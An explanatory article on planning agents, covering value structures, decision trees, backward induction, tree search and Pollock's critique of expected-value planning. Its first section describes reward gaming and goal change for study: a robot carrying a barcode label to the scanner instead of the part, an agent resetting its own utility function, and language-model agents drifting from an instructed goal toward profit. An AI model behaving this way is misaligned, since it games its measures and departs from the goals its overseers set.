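# Artificial agents that plan by expected value and revise their own values

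## The parts of a planning agent and what counts as changing its values

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some objective. Examples include chess programs, warehouse robots and software assistants that carry out tasks on the web. Many of these agents plan. They list the courses of action open to them, predict what each might lead to, score the possible outcomes and choose the course with the highest expected value, which is the average of its outcomes' scores weighted by probability. Some also learn from experience what is worth pursuing, and a few can change the standards they use to score outcomes.

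Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own objective. It might abandon the objective its designers gave it, or it might have good reason to protect it. The objective might also change without anybody choosing the change. The debate is harder to follow because "goal", "reward" and "value" are each used in several senses, and an argument that holds for one sense can fail for another.

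### Observation, belief, plan, action

A delivery robot works in a building with a storeroom at one end and a workshop at the other. A machine in the workshop has broken down, and the robot must bring a replacement part before noon. It can take a short corridor, where the door is sometimes locked, or a longer route through the loading bay. This example adapts one from Poole and Mackworth's textbook of artificial intelligence. In the textbook's section *Prototypical Applications*, the designer gives the robot prior knowledge, such as a map, and the robot adds to this from experience. It receives stimuli from cameras and sonar, and it outputs motor commands. Its goals specify what to deliver and when, and its preferences settle trade-offs, such as between speed and safety.

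A later section of the textbook, *Agents and Environments*, divides any such agent into a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn light, sound or a bump into percepts, which are the data the controller receives. The controller keeps a belief state, which is everything the agent has remembered. At each time step, it uses the current belief state *s* and percept *p* to compute an updated belief state, remember(*s*, *p*), and a command, command(*s*, *p*). The body then tries to carry out the command, and the result shows up in the next percept.

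In one turn of the loop, the robot's camera might show the corridor door shut at 11:40. The controller stores that fact, calculates that waiting would probably take longer than the detour, and commands the wheels to turn the robot around. The wheels carry out the command only approximately, because a robot has momentum and floors are slippery, so the controller has to check the camera again. In a planning agent, forecasting is part of the command function. A thermostat's command function is much simpler and includes no forecast. The body can even act without the controller, as in the textbook's example of a stop button.

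An agent's belief state can hold more than beliefs. According to *Agents and Environments*, it may contain a map or a probability distribution over states of the world, but also an estimate of how good each action is, the goals still outstanding and the steps the agent intends to take. Because facts and values are stored in the same memory, anyone checking whether an agent's values have changed has to sort the contents by what they do.

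### World model, policy, reward, value estimate, utility function

The world model predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. The robot's world model consists of the floor plan and a few learned figures, such as a nine in ten chance that the corridor door is open. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. For example, one policy is to take the corridor at the junction before 11:45 and the loading bay after that.

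Reward is a number that the agent receives at each step and learns from. Suppose a scanner on the workshop bench reads the part's barcode and sends the robot a reward of 100 if the part arrives before noon and 60 if it arrives late. The reward at every other step is 0, including at the corridor entrance, so the robot can't use the reward there to judge how good it is to be there. To judge that, it needs a value estimate, a learned prediction of the total reward still to come. If the door is open nine times in ten, and a locked door means a detour and a late delivery, the correct estimate for the corridor entrance is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96.

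The introduction to Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook on the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, calls rewards primary and values secondary, because values are only predictions of rewards and would not exist without them. Yet an agent chooses actions by value, since the action with the best immediate reward may lead to states where little reward follows. Values are also much harder to determine, because the environment provides rewards directly, while the agent has to estimate values and keep re-estimating them from everything it observes.

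The utility function is the function by which the agent scores outcomes or whole histories for their own sake. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give it a precise form. A history *h* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and the utility function *u* assigns a number to each history. The agent's total is a discounted sum,

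*u*(*h*₁) + γ*u*(*h*₂) + γ²*u*(*h*₃) + …,

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the successively longer histories and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. (The sum of 96 above leaves discounting out.) Reinforcement learning is then the special case in which *u*(*h*) is simply the last reward received.

The more general version, a utility function over histories, can distinguish between actions that earn the same reward. Suppose a loose barcode label is lying in the storeroom and the robot could carry the label, instead of the part, to the scanner. The reward would be 100 either way, so a robot whose utility function is the last reward scores the two trips alike. A utility function over histories can take the robot's own actions into account and give 0 to any history in which the robot picked up a label and left the part behind. Everitt and colleagues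 regard this as the main advantage of utility functions over plain reward.

Three lines of work supplied these parts. Scoring options by expected utility came from economics and game theory by way of decision analysis. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) traces it back to the utilitarian philosophers Bentham and Mill. The search for a sequence of actions that brings about a described state of the world came from planning programs in symbolic AI. Reinforcement learning added the estimates. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, an early success from the 1990s, learned to evaluate positions in a game with about 10²⁰ of them and eventually played better than the best human players.

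### Three kinds of change

An agent's value structure is everything in it that ranks outcomes, including its utility or reward function, its learned value estimates and its priorities among its goals. The agent's world model is separate, but the two together determine what the agent does, so the same change in behaviour can come from a change in either one.

The robot might stop using the corridor because the caretaker has started locking the door more often, and it has lowered its estimate of the chance that the door is open from nine in ten to one in two. This changes its belief about what taking the corridor will lead to. It still values prompt delivery as much as before, but the loading bay is now the better way to achieve it.

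If the robot has no world model, it might instead keep a value estimate for each place in the building. After some weeks of locked doors, its estimate for the corridor entrance has dropped from 96 to about 80 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60). The estimate has changed, but the scanner still gives rewards of 100 and 60, and the utility function is still the reward. Similarly, a chess program that improves its estimate of a position has not changed its goal. Sutton and Barto give a simple example of a program that learns noughts and crosses by keeping a table of its estimated chance of winning from every position. Won positions are set to 1, lost and drawn positions to 0, and all others start at 0.5. Over many games, the estimates for unfinished positions change, sometimes by a lot, while the values for finished ones stay the same.

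The remaining possibility is a new utility function, which is the only kind of change that alters the agent's ultimate goals. If the robot now assigns a utility of 100 to any day that ends with a full battery and none to deliveries, it stays on the charger. It does so even though its beliefs about the door and its old estimates of how much reward each place in the building leads to may be accurate.

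Everitt and colleagues have a chess example of it. An agent plays by typing its moves into a text interface and receives a reward that depends on legal moves and wins. The interface has a bug: it also accepts a command that resets the agent's utility function to return 1 whatever happens. After that command every position is perfect, including a lost one. (Whether an agent would issue the command is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its own future.)

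One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the new number can be wrong. The door is open some fraction of the time, and the corridor entrance leads to some average reward, so a new belief about the door or a new estimate for the entrance can be more or less accurate than the old one. But no measurement of the building could show that a full battery deserves a utility of 100. Changing that number would be very bad by the old utility function and an improvement by the new one, and the agent may have no other standard for judging the change.

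Ordinary learning is not self-modification, though the word "policy" can make it look that way. Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps an estimate for each pairing of a situation with an action, changes the robot's habits from one week to the next. Sutton and Barto define a policy, roughly, as a mapping from situations to actions, so in their sense learning does change the policy. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a function from the entire history to the next action. By that definition, a Q-learning robot follows a single policy for its whole life. Its behaviour at the junction changes because its history has grown, and the rule for turning histories into actions included the learning from the start. Everitt and colleagues reserve "self-modification" for an action that selects a different policy or utility function for the next step, and they state explicitly that Q-learning and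 the related algorithm SARSA do not modify the policy in this sense.

An agent can change its goals without changing its values. Dennis points out that in planning programs a goal is a state of the world that either holds or does not, such as "enough paper clips", whereas a utility maximiser would aim for "as many paper clips as possible". She also describes a layered agent in which a higher function, concerned with the good of humanity, sets the agent to making paper clips, judges at some point that the world has enough of them, and selects another product. The delivery robot does something similar whenever it finishes a job and goes off to recharge. Its current goal and priorities change, but its top-level function stays the same. The agent has changed its mind about what to do, and that change should be classed with the beliefs and estimates that prompted it.

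The three-way division will not settle every case for an agent whose objective refers to learned concepts. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) discusses an agent that keeps its goals word for word while its concepts change. Its example is a person who decides that the category of pets should include cows, and so starts to protect cows. Similarly, if the robot's utility function refers to "the workshop", and its learned concept of a workshop expands to include the annex next door, it will start to count parts left in the annex as delivered. Formally that is a change of belief, but in practice it has much the same effect as a new utility function.

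The distinction between an agent's estimates and its ends can also become unclear. Herd and colleagues observe that in people, things that predict reward become rewarding themselves, which is how money comes to seem worth having. Suppose the scanner stopped giving reward and the robot, despite having plenty of time to learn this, kept hurrying to the bench. It would be odd to say that the robot merely expected reward there. If a system has no separately written utility function, changing the rewards and watching how it behaves may provide the best available evidence of whether its estimates or its ends have changed.

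### Drift and substitution

Value drift, one way an agent's values can go wrong, is a change in its value structure that neither the agent nor its designers decided on. Designers who install a learning rule have decided on the corrections it makes, so an estimate that falls from 96 to 80 because the door is locked more often has not drifted. Drift would occur if routine retraining on old delivery logs unintentionally made the robot give less and less weight to punctuality.

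In goal substitution, the agent pursues something else in place of the intended goal. This is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can diverge from the goal, as the number of barcode scans can differ from the number of parts delivered. A designer who writes "maximise scans" into the robot on the first day causes substitution without drift, since nothing changes afterwards. The punctuality case is drift without substitution, because the robot still delivers parts. A robot that began by delivering parts and gradually shifted, unnoticed, to collecting scans shows both.

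Researchers define drift differently. Herd and colleagues use a definition similar to the one above, calling changes that come about through learning "drift" and changes that the agent makes on purpose "hacking". In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define "goal drift" by behaviour alone, as an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed goal over time. Their agents are language models (AI systems trained on text) that manage a simulated share portfolio under an instruction such as minimising carbon emissions, while news items and emails push them towards profit. Drift shows in what the agents buy and sell. Arike, Donoway and colleagues make no claim about the agents' internal states, so an agent can drift in their sense without a change in anything that deserves to be called a utility function.

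The same study discusses "intrinsification", in which an agent adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent objective. Its result makes this substitution, and if nobody chose the change, its origin also makes it drift. "Wireheading" broadly means gaining reward or apparent success by interfering with the signal or the measure, but usage varies. Herd and colleagues apply the term to an agent that deliberately edits its own motivation system. Everitt and colleagues reserve it for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and state that this is not a form of self-modification. By their definition, a robot that carries a loose label to the scanner is wireheading, but a robot that rewrites its own scoring rule is not.

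## Plans as decision trees scored by expected value

At the junction, the delivery robot must compare a reliable route with a faster one that may be closed. A decision tree sets out such a problem so that a program can solve it by arithmetic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the tree's parts. At a choice node, the agent picks which branch to follow. At a chance node, an event outside the agent's control determines the branch, and each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends at a leaf, a final outcome to which the agent's utility function assigns a number.

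Suppose the robot scores this delivery from 0, if the part never arrives, to 10, if it arrives with plenty of time to spare. The long route through the loading bay is always open and scores 8. The corridor scores 10 if the door is open, which happens seven times in ten. If the door is locked, the robot can wait for the caretaker, which scores 4 because the part will probably be late, or turn back and take the long route, which scores 6.

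```
Choose a route
├─ Long route ................................ 8
└─ Short route
   ├─ Door open (probability 0.7) ............ 10
   └─ Door locked (probability 0.3)
      ├─ Wait for the caretaker .............. 4
      └─ Go round by the loading bay ......... 6
```

### Working back from the leaves

The robot can't score the short route until it knows what it would do at a locked door, so it starts at the far end of the tree. Each kind of node has its own rule for the value *V*:

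- Leaf: *V* = the utility of the outcome
- Chance node: *V* = *p*₁*V*₁ + *p*₂*V*₂ + …, the average of the branches weighted by probability
- Choice node: *V* = max(*V*₁, *V*₂, …), the value of the best branch

The locked door is a choice node worth max(4, 6) = 6. The short route leads to a chance node worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The junction is therefore worth max(8, 8.8) = 8.8, and the robot takes the short route.

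Decision theorists call this procedure backward induction. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) bases it on the principle of optimality from dynamic programming. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point along the way.

The result is a strategy, with an instruction for every choice node the robot might reach. A fixed sequence of moves does worse. If the plan were "drive to the corridor, go through the door, drive to the bench", the robot would be stuck whenever it found the door locked. If being stuck scores 0, the short route scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The loading bay route scores 8, so a planner that considered only fixed sequences would choose it. The instruction to turn back is used on only three trips in ten, but it adds 1.8 to the short route's score, which makes that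 route the better choice.

The decision also depends on the probability *p* that the door is open. The short route scores 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which equals 8 when *p* is 0.5. If *p* is below 0.5, the robot would go by the loading bay.

Classical planning programs in AI searched for a course of action that was certain to reach a goal. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes searching for a plan with high expected utility instead. Its example is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail but fails one time in ten when it tries to move to the next room, so no fixed list of moves could guarantee the coffee. The paper also mentions other standards a designer might set, such as reaching the goal with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disaster. Backward induction uses highest expected value as its standard, though philosophers dispute whether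 that is the right one.

### What the scores take for granted

The calculation needs probabilities. The robot might get its figure of 0.7 by counting how often it has found the door open, or a designer might supply it. The theory works either way, but the answer is only as accurate as the probability used.

It also needs a utility scale on which the distances between numbers are meaningful, because the order of the outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose the long route scored 9.5 instead of 8. An open corridor would still be the best outcome and the long route the next best, but the long route would now beat the short route's expected value of 8.8.

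The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how gambles can be used to measure how far apart outcomes are in value. In this example, the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. If the agent considers the long route exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, the long route is worth 8.

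John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when an agent's preferences fit such a scale. They used four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
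- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent has the same chance of getting some third thing in place of either.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility under a single utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Multiplying every utility in the robot's tree by 10 and adding 5 turns 8.8 and 8 into 93 and 85, and the robot still goes down the corridor.

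The Independence axiom lets the robot decide what to do at a locked door without considering the open-door case. At a locked door, the robot ranks going round above waiting. Consider two plans that each have a seven in ten chance of an open door and differ only in whether the robot goes round or waits if the door is locked. By Independence, the robot ranks the plan that includes going round above the one that includes waiting. Without the axiom, its choice at a locked door might depend on what it would have gained from an open one.

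The best-known argument for Transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B and B for C, and then pay a small fee to swap C for A. It ends up with A again, minus the fee, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Continuity is harder to accept when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people think ten dollars could never be worth any chance of death, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

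Backward induction also requires that the agent's ranking of subtrees, the parts of a tree that begin at some later node, does not depend on how it reached them. Tarsney states that any expected-utility maximiser has this property, choosing among subtrees without regard to its own past choices or the rest of the tree. Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, calls a closely related condition "subtree perfectness", meaning that the solution to the whole problem, restricted to one part, must also solve that part on its own. At the locked door, the robot compares 6 with 4 and ignores the guaranteed 8 it could have had. An agent can still care about how it reached an outcome, for instance by breaking a promise, but the description of the outcome must then include the path, which a utility function over whole histories allows.

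When the robot takes the maximum at the locked door, a choice node, it assumes that it will still choose by its current utilities once it gets there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how this assumption can fail with the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but will want to stay on their island once he has heard them. A naïve planner counts "listen, then sail home" among its options. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and scores its present options accordingly, so Ulysses has himself tied to the mast.

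The same correction applies to the robot. Suppose a battery-saving routine takes over at every locked door and sends the robot to its charger, abandoning the delivery. That branch is worth 0 by the robot's present utilities, which lowers the short route's expected value to 7, so the long route scores higher. Hammond argued in earlier work that only agents that maximise expected utility can be sure of carrying out whichever path looks best at the start. Some defenders of rival theories reply that an agent can resolve to stick to its original plan, even when its preferences at a later node favour something else.

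### Why no agent can draw the whole tree

The robot's tree has four leaves, but an agent with *b* options at each of *d* steps faces *b* to the power *d* branches, and more if its actions have uncertain results. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) gives about 35 options per turn in chess and 180 in Go. Ten turns of chess, five for each player, give about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines of play. A computer checking a billion lines a second would need a month to get through them, and over a million years for ten turns of Go. Hammond notes that computers have worked out perfect play in chess only for positions with seven pieces or fewer, while the game starts with 32.

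Different branches often lead to the same situation, or state, and an agent can save work by solving each state once. The office robot described by Boutilier and colleagues has five possible locations, five degrees of tidiness in the laboratory and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is holding coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states, few enough to find the best action for each one. But every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number, and twenty more would bring it to over 400 million.

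### Cutting the tree short

The simplest remedy is to stop at a fixed depth and put an estimate where the rest of the tree would have been. Dearden and Boutilier (2013), in *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains*, write the value of a state *s* as its estimated value if the search stops there, and otherwise as

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + β × max over actions *a* of Σ Pr(*t* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*t*),

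where *R*(*s*) is the immediate reward, *t* ranges over the states the action might lead to, and β is a discount factor. This is the same alternation of averages and maxima as in the robot's tree, with reward collected along the way.

In the worked example, the search goes two actions deep and β is 0.9. In one state the agent might reach next, action A is worth 2.1 and action B is worth 0.3. The agent would choose A there, so the state is worth its own reward of 0.5 plus 0.9 × 2.1, or 2.39. The search repeats this for the other states one step away, averages the results for each action available now, and picks the action with the higher average.

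The agent then carries out that one action, observes the result and searches again from there. If the robot finds the door open, it can discard what it worked out about waiting and turning back, and use the time to look further ahead. Hammond describes a similar cycle for any decision-maker with limited resources: decide, drop the branches the decision ruled out, add detail to what remains, and decide again.

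Dearden and Boutilier observe that a search to a fixed depth tends to be greedy, favouring immediate reward over long-term gain, and that good estimates of value at the points where the search stops partly correct this. Bad estimates can reverse a decision. If the robot's search stops at the locked door and puts the value of being there at 3 instead of 6, the short route scores 7.9, which is lower than the long route's score. The robot then chooses the worse route, even though its utilities and probabilities are right.

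An omitted branch is harder to correct than a poor estimate. Hammond retells the story of the sirens from the point of view of the sailors who died on the sirens' island. Their tree had two branches, a direct route that got them home early and a detour that got them home late. Of those two, the direct route was the rational choice. Adjusting the utilities of "early" and "late" would not have saved them, because the tree lacked the node where they heard the singing.

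A planner can also save work by pruning, or leaving out branches that can't affect the decision. Suppose the door is open only four times in ten, and the robot has already scored the long route at 8. It evaluates the locked-door branch first, which contributes 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. No outcome scores above 10, so the open-door branch can add at most 0.4 × 10 = 4. The short route is therefore worth at most 7.6, and the robot can reject it without examining the open-door branch. Dearden and Boutilier call this utility pruning.

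Their other method, expectation pruning, requires a known bound on the error in the estimates. In their example, the best action found so far is worth 7 and every estimate is accurate to within 1, so another action can be better only if its estimate is above 6. An action with an estimate of 4 needs no further search. Neither method changes the decision as long as the bounds are correct.

A planner that can inspect only a limited number of nodes in a decision tree must decide whether to look at many options briefly or a few in depth. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, analysed this choice mathematically for trees whose nodes are good or bad at random and a planner that must choose in advance which nodes to inspect. Under most conditions, the best plan was to search deeply, considering just two options at each node. Breadth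 was better only when good nodes were rare and the planner could inspect few nodes, and then often only slightly. The model gives the planner no initial reason to favour any branch. Real planners usually have one, but Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe argue that such knowledge would strengthen the case for depth because it leaves fewer options worth inspecting.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search uses the results so far to choose which branches of the tree to explore next. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 for playing Go, and Świechowski and colleagues report that it raised Go programs from average to advanced amateur level. In its basic form, it requires only the rules of the game, with no expert advice on what makes a position good.

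*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes the four steps that the algorithm repeats. In selection, it moves down the existing tree until it reaches a node with untried options. In expansion, it adds one of them to the tree. In simulation, it plays random actions from there until the game ends or it reaches a depth limit. In backpropagation, it adds the result to the running totals of every node it passed through. After thousands of repetitions, the tree is deeper where results have been good.

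Selection has to balance branches that have done well against branches it has barely tried. The usual rule, in the form given by *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024), is to follow the branch with the highest value of

*W* / *N*c + *C* × √(ln *N*p / *N*c).

Here *W* is the total reward from simulations through that branch, *N*c and *N*p are the numbers of visits to the branch and to the node above it, and *C* sets the weight on exploration, with √2 as a common default. The first term is the branch's average reward. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the algorithm visits the branch and slowly grows as it visits other branches from the same node.

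Suppose the algorithm has run 20 simulations from the junction, with the robot's utilities divided by 10 so that they run from 0 to 1. Five simulations took the long route, each worth 0.8. The other 15 took the short route. The door was open in 11 of these, and in the 4 where it was locked, the robot waited twice and went round twice. The short route's total is 11 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 13, an average of about 0.87. Adding the bonuses gives about 1.50 for the short route and 1.89 for the long one, so the next simulation takes the long route, even though its average is lower. The long route gets a larger bonus because it has had fewer trials, and another trial helps to test whether its average is too low.

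Early estimates are biased because a random simulation waits at the locked door as often as it goes round. These simulations value the short route at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 on average, below its true value of 8.8. As the tree grows to include the locked door, selection increasingly favours going round, and the average rises towards 8.8. The robot can stop the search at any moment and take the route with the best average so far. This is useful for a machine with a deadline, though stopping early means relying on averages from few trials.

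### Learned models and learned estimates

Random play is a crude way to judge a position, and later programs replaced it with a trained neural network. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, therefore lists an evaluation step in place of the basic algorithm's simulation step. In this step, the program estimates the value of each new node and passes that estimate back up the tree. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with deep reinforcement learning in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For each new position, AlphaZero's network estimates the result and gives each legal move a probability. The search uses the estimate as the leaf value and the probabilities to focus on promising moves. AlphaZero plans with the actual rules of the game, so its world model is exact.

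A robot in a building has no such rulebook. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, also learns its world model. It turns the current position into a set of numbers called a latent state. From a latent state and a candidate move, it predicts the next latent state and the reward, and it estimates values further along in the same way. The search runs over these latent states, which don't have to correspond to recognisable board positions.

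*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent whose search is easier to inspect. The agent plays a strategy game in which each side repeatedly chooses which military buildings to buy, sometimes from thousands of combinations. It searches two steps ahead using three learned components. The first ranks the possible purchases and keeps 5 to 20 for the agent and 3 to 10 for the opponent at each point. The second predicts the state of the battlefield 30 seconds later, and the third estimates the probability of winning from that state.

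Since the search procedure is sound, Lam and colleagues attribute the agent's mistakes to the learned parts, and they had AI researchers write rules to catch them. One rule flagged any prediction in which a base regained health, which the game does not allow. Another compared the estimated chance of winning before and after swapping the top and bottom halves of the map, since the swap should not change the estimate. The researchers found flaws that nobody had noticed.

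A base that regains health shows an error in the agent's world model, while a chance of winning that changes with the swap shows an error in its value estimates. Only the estimates belong to the agent's value structure. The method works because the agent's states are descriptions that people can read. Lam and colleagues exclude agents like MuZero because no technique available in 2022 could reliably translate their latent states into such descriptions.

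### Planning with language models

The standard way for a program to play chess is still to search ahead to a cutoff and estimate the value of the positions there; Hammond, writing in January 2026, uses recent chess software as his example. Many newer agents plan differently. In the "language agents" that Tarsney describes, a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and updates it as feedback comes in. The cycle of planning, acting and observing is the same as in Dearden and Boutilier's algorithm, but the plan is text. It may include "if the door is locked, go round" without giving a probability that the door is locked or a score for going round, and options that the model never wrote down play no part in the decision.

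Designers can supply the missing parts by having the language model propose several next steps, predict the result of each and score it, and then running an ordinary tree search over the answers. The language model then serves as the world model, estimates the values of the leaves, and prunes the tree by proposing only a few steps. Its errors in each role affect the plan just as the robot's errors about the door did.

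A language agent without numerical utilities might still behave as though it had them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy the four axioms, whatever computation produces them. Some writers expect capable agents to come to satisfy the axioms, because breaking them exposes an agent to sure losses, such as those from the money pump, and training should remove whatever causes losses. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, although he assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own analysis. One weakness is that training can only penalise losses that occur during training. An agent with circular preferences loses nothing until someone offers it the right sequence of trades, and an agent trained to book travel or repair software may never encounter one.

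## Objections to adopting the plan with the highest expected value

The delivery robot took the short route because that plan scored 8.8 and the long route scored 8. The comparison left out any other jobs the robot might have and the time it spends calculating. It also assumed that the robot would still rank the outcomes the same way when it reached a locked door. Critics of expected-value planning have objected to each of these simplifications. Most of these critics still use probabilities and utilities, but disagree about what an agent should use them to score and how often.

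### Plans that affect one another

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that an agent in the real world cannot choose the plan with the highest expected value, because usually no such plan exists.

He first describes classical decision theory, in which the agent picks one action at a time from a set of alternatives. This works only if the agent's decisions don't affect one another. For example, a delivery vehicle with a low battery might do best to recharge before it delivers a package. But if it also decides to use a cheap charging station on the far side of town, where other jobs will keep it busy all afternoon, it would do better to deliver the package first.

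The value of an action can also depend on which other actions the agent takes. Pollock imagines a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once risks damaging the truck's springs, but may still have a higher expected value than carrying only the gold or only the silver. Two separate trips would be better still, but an agent that compares single actions never considers them together. Pollock concludes that the agent should choose between plans, which are groups of actions.

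Pollock counts two plans as competitors if carrying out both is worth less than carrying out at least one of them alone. For example, if an office robot is told to take a copy of a document to either of two offices, its plans to visit each office compete, because the second trip would take effort and gain nothing. The obvious rule is then to adopt a plan only if no competitor has a higher expected value.

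Pollock argues that the robot would never adopt a plan under this rule. Suppose visiting the first office scores 5, visiting the second scores 4, and recharging afterwards adds 3. The first office beats the second. But "second office, then recharge" still competes with the first-office plan, and beats it with a score of 7. "First office, then recharge" scores 8 and beats that, until the robot thinks of another job to add to the second-office plan. As long as there is always something else worth doing, every plan has a better competitor. Banning combined plans would stop the regress, but it would also rule out the truck's two trips.

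Only a universal plan, which covers everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence, cannot be extended. Pollock accepts that an agent could in principle compare universal plans by expected value, but no real agent could construct one. Even an agent that considered only 300 yes-or-no facts would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations, which is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which Pollock puts at 10⁷⁸.

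He adds a puzzle to show how quickly the numbers become unmanageable. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. The player earns 100 dollars if the arm succeeds. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to press a button, and between presses can pay a dollar to see which blocks are left.

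The first press of any button is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53 dollars on average. A block that is still there after one press must be greasy, so a second press is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 dollars. The best plan is to press every button once and never look at the blocks. Everyone Pollock asked found this plan quickly, but none of the decision-theoretic planning programs he had surveyed could solve the puzzle. A program that tracked its own uncertainty about the blocks would have to consider more than 10⁷⁴⁰ states of knowledge.

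The puzzle supports Pollock's point about computation better than his point about optimality, because it has a best plan and people find that plan without examining every state.

### Improving the whole set of plans

Pollock's alternative is "locally global planning". The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. A master plan is far smaller than a universal plan, because it covers only the circumstances that the agent has already planned for. The agent judges a new plan *P* by the difference it makes to the master plan *M*, which Pollock calls its marginal expected value:

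MEV(*P*, *M*) = EV(*M* + *P*) − EV(*M*).

A change may also drop some plans and add others. A truck that finds a cheaper petrol station should drop its plan to visit the old one, since it can fill its tank only once. Pollock's rule is that an agent may rationally make a change if and only if the change raises the expected value of the master plan. The agent then looks for another improvement, and the search has no end point. This differs from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that reaches a set threshold, because Pollock's agent replaces even a good enough plan when it finds a better one.

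The delivery robot can test the method if it has a second job. Suppose a crate in the loading bay also has to go to the workshop, and getting it there is worth 3. A special trip costs 2, so the crate adds only 1 if the robot takes the part by the short route. If the robot takes the long route, it passes the crate and can pick it up at no cost. (A robot that has turned back from a locked door is too late to stop for it.)

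| Master plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Short route only | 8.8 |
| Long route only | 8 |
| Short route, then a special trip for the crate | 9.8 |
| Long route, collecting the crate on the way | 11 |

The robot begins with the short route. When it learns about the crate, it adds a special trip, which raises the master plan's expected value from 8.8 to 9.8. It then considers replacing both the short route and the special trip with the long route and the crate, which would add another 1.2. The long route is worse than the short one when the robot compares only the two routes, but it is part of the best combination.

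However, the method can get stuck on an inferior plan. If the special trip carries a penalty of 4 instead of 2, adding it to the short route lowers the total from 8.8 to 7.8. Switching to the long route without the crate lowers the total from 8.8 to 8. A robot that tries one alteration at a time rejects both and stays at 8.8, although making both changes together would raise the total to 11. Pollock's rule permits changes with several parts, but it doesn't specify which ones to try.

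Pollock hopes to keep the search manageable with four working assumptions. First, plans that an agent builds to achieve valuable goals will normally be worth something. Second, the values of two plans will normally add up when the agent combines them. Third, a practical amount of reasoning will uncover the exceptions. Fourth, the agent can often repair a conflict without planning everything again. His suggestions for the third and fourth mostly concern plans that reduce each other's value. In the crate example the plans help each other, and a robot that checked only for conflicts would miss the opportunity. Pollock presents this part of the theory as tentative and says it remains to be seen whether a program could find such interactions efficiently.

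Defenders of classical decision theory can answer that Pollock lists the options wrongly. The theory compares options that exclude one another, and "take the short route" and "fetch the crate" do not. If the robot lists the four combinations in the table and picks the one with the highest score, it gets 11 at once, even when a special trip takes 4 off the score. The truck's list should likewise include "two trips". No agent can list everything it might ever do, but it can choose the best of the options it has thought of.

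Pollock replies that enlarging the problem can change which plan is best, so the result depends on where the agent stops adding options. That is true, but his own agent's results depend on which changes it happens to consider. Both sides prefer 11 to 8.8 because of expected value. Pollock shows that an agent can go wrong by scoring fragments of its plans separately, and he offers a rule for agents that must act before they finish thinking. He still uses expected value to compare master plans, so he has not replaced it as the measure.

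Pollock (2003) thinks the expected-value formula needs repair. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* discusses an imaginary gene that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but not a cause, so a calculation based on the probability of cancer among smokers would advise against a harmless pleasure. Pollock follows other philosophers in instead using the probability that an action will cause an outcome. This changes some of the probabilities in a decision tree, but the method of working back from the leaves stays the same.

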